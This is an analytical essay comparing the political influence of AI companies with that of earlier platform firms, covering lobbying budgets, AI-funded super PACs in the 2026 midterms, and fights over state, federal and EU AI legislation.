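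### How much the companies spend on lobbying

AI firms spend little on lobbyists compared with these fortunes. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. OpenAI's operations lost about $7.5 million every 90 minutes. The three companies have spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $26.3 million in 2025.

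Comparing companies of a similar size is a better test. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, the same as Facebook's in 2011 before adjusting for inflation.

| Company and period | Revenue | Federal lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2011 | $3.7 billion | $1.35 million | $0.36 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $1.76 million | $0.48 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $27 billion | Less than $7.5 million | Less than $0.28 |
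| Meta, 2025 | $201 billion | $26.3 million | $0.13 |

The third row is only an upper limit, because POGO's total includes Nvidia's lobbying. OpenAI spent a slightly larger share of its revenue on lobbying than Facebook did at the same size, but both spent less than 0.05%. AI firms' lobbying is also growing more slowly than their revenue, as Facebook's did. On this measure, AI firms are behaving much as the platforms did.

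Some published totals are larger, such as the record $130 million that Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) reported for AI lobbying in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders. Lobbying disclosures don't break down spending by issue, so a company that lobbies on both taxes and AI may add more to such a total than it spent on AI. The disclosures also leave out a lot, including most advertising and all lobbying of state governments.

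A company can lobby more without gaining power, because it needs more lobbyists to keep the same influence when it faces more bills. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress. Anthropic has donated to the side that favors regulation, which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, overlooked when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

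### Why so little money goes into politics

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock noticed that businesses spent surprisingly little on politicians, considering what governments could do for them. Suppose, for example, that a bill would cost OpenAI 5% of $40 billion in annual revenue, or $2 billion a year. If another $10 million of lobbying had just a 1% chance of stopping the bill, the expected saving would be $20 million in the first year alone, twice the cost of the lobbying. By this reasoning, OpenAI should keep spending until another $10 million would have less than a 0.5% chance of success. It spent only $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, though investors would gladly have funded more.

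*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that companies would give much more if donations bought policy. Candidates, parties and campaign groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent close to $2 trillion a year. Most of the campaign money came from individuals rather than companies, and corporate committees usually gave far less than the law allowed. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of whether donations changed how members of Congress voted. In roughly three cases out of four, the studies found no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. Legislators' party, beliefs and constituents explained their votes far better.

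They concluded that most donors give as a way of taking part in politics, much as people join a cause, and that donors give more as they get richer.

Some money buys access to politicians, but access is cheap. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices to meet with ordinary local campaign donors. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the people were donors, and senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can already meet the president, and a tenfold rise in their companies' revenue can't get them ten times as many hours with a senator.

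If a lack of money never limited the platforms' influence, getting rich faster adds much less to AI firms' influence than the revenue table would lead one to expect. Facebook in 2011 and OpenAI in 2024 could each have afforded ten times as many lobbyists as they had. Both evidently thought the extra lobbyists would not be worth the money, or that hiring them would look bad.

This argument has gaps. Money could have more effect on which bills reach a vote in Congress than on the votes themselves. It can also have influence without being spent, if a legislator drops a bill because a billionaire might fund an opponent. And the 2003 research predates the 2010 court decisions that led to super PACs. The 2024 elections cost roughly $15 billion, about 0.05% of the American economy, up from about 0.03% in 2000, but $15 billion is still a small sum for an industry that is raising tens of billions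 at a time.

### Paying for institutions instead of lobbyists

People who think the new fortunes will matter more than the old ones can reasonably argue that lobbying and donations are the wrong things to count. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that super PACs and gifts to projects such as President Trump's ballroom may achieve more than lobbyists do while the White House dictates AI policy. A patient donor can go further and build a network. One grant pays for university research, another trains young specialists who take jobs in congressional offices, and a third supports journalists who report on the research. Each grant makes the others more useful, and almost none of this spending appears in lobbying disclosures.

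The brothers Charles and David Koch, whose money came from oil and manufacturing, built such a network of think tanks, university centres and local activists over several decades. One of the first networks to influence AI policy was funded by a fortune from the platform era. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, has been the main funder of a foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, that supports research on the dangers of AI and has helped to pay for AI specialists to work in Congress.

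AI fortunes could fund much larger efforts to influence politics. If foundations spent 5% a year of the $112 billion that Anthropic's founders have pledged, they would spend $5.6 billion, more than the $4.4 billion that all companies and groups reported for federal lobbying in 2024. The founders' stakes are also large enough to buy media companies. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, bought the Washington Post in 2013 for $250 million, which is a little over 1% of the value of one Anthropic founder's stake. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, about a third of the value of all seven founders' stakes combined.

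The influence of such spending is hard to measure because nobody can easily tell what a senator would have believed if a think tank had never existed. Donations are easier to study, since researchers can check whether a senator who received one voted differently. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues named academic capture more often than donations, based on informed opinion rather than measurements of influence.

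Highly visible political spending by the rich can also backfire. In 2020 Zuckerberg and Chan gave more than $400 million to help local officials run elections during the pandemic. Many Republicans saw the donations as an attempt to help Joe Biden, and more than 20 states later banned or restricted private money for running elections. AI founders would face a public that trusts technology leaders even less than it did then.

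The best argument that the speed of enrichment matters is timing. Congress passed Section 230, the law that protected Facebook, in 1996, when Zuckerberg was 11, so his fortune could only help defend existing rules. Anthropic's founders became multibillionaires while Congress was still considering its first major laws on advanced AI. A think tank that helps write the first version of a law may have more influence than one that tries to amend it ten years later. But a network of such groups takes years to build, and some of the laws may pass before the founders have sold many shares. The new donors would also offset some of each other's influence, because Anthropic's founders and many venture capitalists want different rules.

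## What AI firms have won and lost in elections and legislation

Donors from the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, supported light rules and a single national standard. Public First, a network with money from Anthropic and its staff, wanted stricter rules. The results offered little proof that either side's money had changed who sits in Congress.

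Laws are a better test of influence than elections, because a firm can back losing candidates and still get the law it wants. Most large AI firms have so far failed to get the federal law they wanted most, which would override state AI rules, but they have avoided binding federal rules.

### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The network spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans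 through American Mission, and it later added a third committee, Building the Future, to support data centres.

Its main demand is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow AI development and help China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network also set out to defeat legislators who push tougher rules.

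Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and also has one committee for each party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated non-profit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections, and that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network. Even with such a restriction, a company that pays for a group's policy work may free other donors' money for campaigns.

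The two networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children, and their biggest dispute is over preemption.

It is unclear how much Leading the Future has raised. In April 2026 it announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), but two months later Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the figure at more than $75 million. The larger number may include pledges, or money in groups that don't report to the Federal Election Commission.

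Donors can also withdraw money they have promised. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. This was apparently his second donation, since filings still showed the first. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September, and Hashim and Irwin also cite a report that Conway regretted giving to it.

By 6 November, AI super PACs that opposed strict regulation had spent $27.9 million and those that favoured it had spent $44.4 million, by Gage's count. The second figure includes spending by two newer groups that attack politicians with ties to the industry. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions. Platform companies rarely faced opposition spending like this in a congressional election.

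### A very expensive primary in Manhattan

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. Sataua gives slightly higher figures than Sledge, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support.

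Leading the Future's spending helped to defeat Bores, the author of a law it disliked, in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, held much the same view of AI. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

A campaign like this might still succeed if it frightens other legislators. Someone drafting an AI bill in Ohio, for example, could see $8.1 million in hostile advertisements and decide to work on another issue. This kind of influence is very hard to rule out because nobody can count the bills that legislators never wrote. One piece of evidence against it comes from Utah, where the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

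### The retreat from close races

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided races that either party could win. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by then and had $34 million in the bank. Dayen (2026) wrote in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than help them. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

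South Carolina was the exception, as Leading the Future's committees backed the Republican senator Darline Graham and she lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, by 51.1% to 46.7%. Andrews had used the committees' support against Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline". The network spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, although counts of its spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

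The table gives the general-election results that Sataua and Gage report for candidates the two networks supported in competitive races. Graham and Ricketts ran for the Senate and the others for the House.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Moskowitz (Florida) | |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | | Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
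| Public First, Democrats | Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania) | |
| Public First, Republicans | Ricketts (Nebraska) | De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |

Leading the Future's candidates won one of their four races, and Public First's won four of eight. The candidates' party explains these results much better than their sponsor. All four Democrats won, whichever network supported them, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so most of these candidates would probably have had the same result without any AI money.

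Several of the networks' payments also went to primaries, so they are not evidence about the November elections. Leading the Future spent its money for Buckhout on her primary, and Public First did the same for Marques and Ricketts, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

### How a super PAC can win 92% of its races

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raises a very large fund, spends heavily against a few opponents, and gives smaller sums to friendly candidates in both parties. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

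White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated those races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Favourites would usually have won anyway, so backing them raises a super PAC's win rate without changing the results. If Fairshake had lost all 18 of its competitive races, it would still have won 74 of 92, or 80%. A super PAC could reach 99% by spending a little on every incumbent in a safe seat. The win rate in competitive races is more informative, and Fairshake's was only 56%.

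Money for safe candidates can still be useful. The winner of a safe seat will vote on AI bills for years, and Kalla and Broockman found that even ordinary donors get more meetings with congressional staff. White thinks such payments reward loyalty as well as improving the win rate. But buying goodwill from people who were going to hold power anyway gives a donor much less influence than deciding who holds it.

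Fairshake's worst defeat was in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence over Congress came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less to fear. The same could be true of Leading the Future, which never had a victory as impressive as Fairshake's in 2024, when Fairshake took credit for removing Brown from the Senate.

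### What the midterms can't show about cause

A super PAC that loses a close race may still have helped its candidate. Graham lost by 4.4 points, and without several million dollars of advertisements she might have lost by six. She might also have won if Andrews had never had the nickname to use. Determining whether the spending helped or hurt her would require a set of similar races in which the super PAC chose at random where to spend, which no super PAC does.

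The critics' successes are no easier to interpret. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the two newer groups, spent against ten candidates in total, including Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, is the most interesting case because a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat.

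Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records it classed as favourable to AI. It did not report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If 80% of all House Republicans did, for example, 15 picked at random would include 12 on average, so the 13 would be almost no evidence that those records contributed to the losses.

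The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Think Big, which belongs to the same network, praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). A win for either candidate would therefore not show what voters thought of AI regulation.

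Critics of data centres were much more willing to talk about them. Newsweek reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, compared with the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all races and subjects. Still, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) concluded just before the vote that no candidate could credibly say AI had decided the race. It argued that AI mattered mainly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

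### Fights over legislation since 2025

The companies had clearer aims in legislation than in elections, so it is easier to say whether they got what they wanted.

| Date | Question | What most large AI firms wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year halt on state AI laws | Pass it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| September–December 2025 | Safety laws in California and New York | No law, or a weaker one | Both states passed weaker laws than legislators had first proposed |
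| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Include it | Congress left it out, and Trump signed an executive order |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | A single federal standard | A draft bill that did not pass |
| September 2026 | How to respond to safety failures | Voluntary commitments | Six firms signed an accord with Trump |
| Late 2026 | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models | Divided | Three proposals, none of them law |

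In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI developers of state rules. House Republicans then added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that year's main tax and spending bill. Large technology companies lobbied for it, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected, because it would have blocked laws their own states had passed.

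The defeat was less lopsided than the final vote of 99 to 1 implies. Senators had spent days negotiating over a shorter halt, and the vote came only after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned that compromise. Her state had a law to stop AI from copying musicians' voices. Once the halt was certain to fail, even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it. This suggests that the firms had the support of perhaps half the Senate at one stage, and lost it because their proposal threatened something that a few Republicans cared about.

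By November, Republican leaders were trying again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that failed too. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

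An order can't repeal a state law, and privacy campaigners have since opposed each of these moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

### What happened to the state laws

The firms did better at changing state laws than at stopping them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

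New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the law closer to California's. The maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million, which is about what OpenAI now takes in every half hour.

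These changes are probably the best evidence that AI firms have influenced legislation. In each state, the firms objected to particular parts of a bill, and those parts were removed. The governors had their own reasons to be careful, since both states want to keep the industry's jobs and tax revenue, but that worry itself gives the firms structural power. The firms still got new legal duties in two of the country's largest states while they were asking Congress for none.

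States can also use laws they already have. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin note that the suit followed the model of New Mexico's case against Meta, so state lawyers have also been learning from earlier litigation against the platforms.

### A draft bill and a voluntary accord

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Labour unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety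 group complained the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The firms instead got an agreement without legal force. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. They promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that some of the firms were already taking some of these steps. According to the accord, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

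Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter. The accord is much closer to the light oversight that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly asked for in August than to the slowdown that Amodei had called for. People who think the old platform companies still have the most influence predicted that those companies would win when they disagreed with Anthropic. Meta did win here, although Trump had already wanted light rules.

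Support in Congress for stricter rules has since grown. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
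- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

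None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from June, when Trahan herself was offering the firms a three-year freeze. In 2025 the firms wanted a halt on state laws with no federal rules in return. The change suggests that they may now have to accept strict federal rules to get preemption. However, all three proposals will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any that pass.

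### A delay in Europe

Unlike Congress, the European Union passed a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act's duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI firm Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to it in 2026. Most of the high-risk duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

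Business got most of what it asked for, but the main American AI firms gained less. The EU did not postpone its separate duties for developers of large general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and affect OpenAI and Anthropic most directly. The delay mainly helped the banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI. Officials feared that Europe would fall behind, but they also had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards these businesses needed in order to comply were late.

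Platform companies had less success in Brussels. The EU applied its data protection law on schedule in 2018, and in 2022 it passed two laws on large platforms despite heavy lobbying. If European officials are now more willing to make concessions, it is probably because they want AI investment, and they never expected as much from Facebook.

### Why a deadlocked Congress suited Google better

Congress also did little about technology companies in the platform era. In 2018 it narrowed legal protection for websites that promote prostitution. A privacy bill cleared its House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor, and neither did a bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. AI firms face no general federal law in late 2026, so on that measure alone nothing has changed.

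But deadlock in Congress affects platforms and AI firms differently. Platforms already had Section 230, which blocks many state lawsuits and stayed in place when Congress did nothing. AI firms have no equivalent, so states are free to act when Congress doesn't. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that a slow Congress favoured Leading the Future and that differing state laws favoured Anthropic and its allies. Both were happening at once, and the slow pace in Congress was helping to cause the differing state laws.

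The AI firms' failure to get preemption is evidence against their already being stronger than the platforms were. If officials in Washington depended on AI firms too much to refuse them, a preemption law would have been easy to grant, since it costs the government nothing. The failure is weaker evidence that AI firms are less powerful than the platforms, because the platforms also failed to get preemption. After California passed its privacy law in 2018, they asked Congress for a national law that would override it and never got one.

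The absence of federal safety rules is harder to interpret, because only about 1% to 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. At that rate, the 99 or more AI bills in the current Congress would produce one or two laws even if no company had lobbied against any of them. Congress did pass one in April 2025, with support from Meta and Google, that requires websites to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI.

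That law fits either explanation, since Congress may act only when the companies agree or only when almost everyone does. Evidence of influence rather than gridlock would be a bill that had enough votes to pass but failed after the firms objected. Newsom's veto in California comes close, since the legislature had already passed the bill. At the federal level, the only AI proposal known to have nearly passed and then failed is the halt on state laws, which the firms wanted.

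AI firms differ from the platforms more in the opposition they face than in their legislative record. The platforms had rich opponents on particular issues, such as film studios on online piracy and hotels on Airbnb, but these were usually businesses protecting their own sales. No national network of super PACs tried to elect people who would regulate Facebook. In California's 2020 vote on whether drivers were employees, Uber and its allies spent more than $200 million, roughly ten times as much as the unions on the other side. In 2026, by contrast, AI firms that oppose regulation were outspent, partly by the employees and chief executive of another AI firm.

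### Whether a divided industry counts as one interest

In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer. If all of this counts as money from one industry, the industry was certain to both win and lose. White had the same problem in Colorado, where she recorded Manny Rutinel's victory as a win for the side with AI money but warned that the other AI super PACs probably didn't see it that way.

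Wins and losses are better counted by issue. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future want different laws on preemption and safety testing, so when one wins, the other usually loses. They have much more in common on data centres, because both need land and electricity. In November, voters rejected the industry's position on data centres almost everywhere they could vote on it. A critic who thinks nobody should build advanced AI would put the two networks on the same side, since both have donors who expect to get rich from it.

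Platform companies also fought each other, as when Microsoft supported Australia's law on paying for news, which Google opposed. But Microsoft was trying to use Google's trouble to gain customers, whereas Anthropic is asking for rules that would also apply to itself.

A company has to change little to support a transparency bill when it already publishes most of what the bill requires. A vote on the MONITOR Act would help show how divided the AI firms are, because requiring approval before release could delay Anthropic's next model as easily as OpenAI's.
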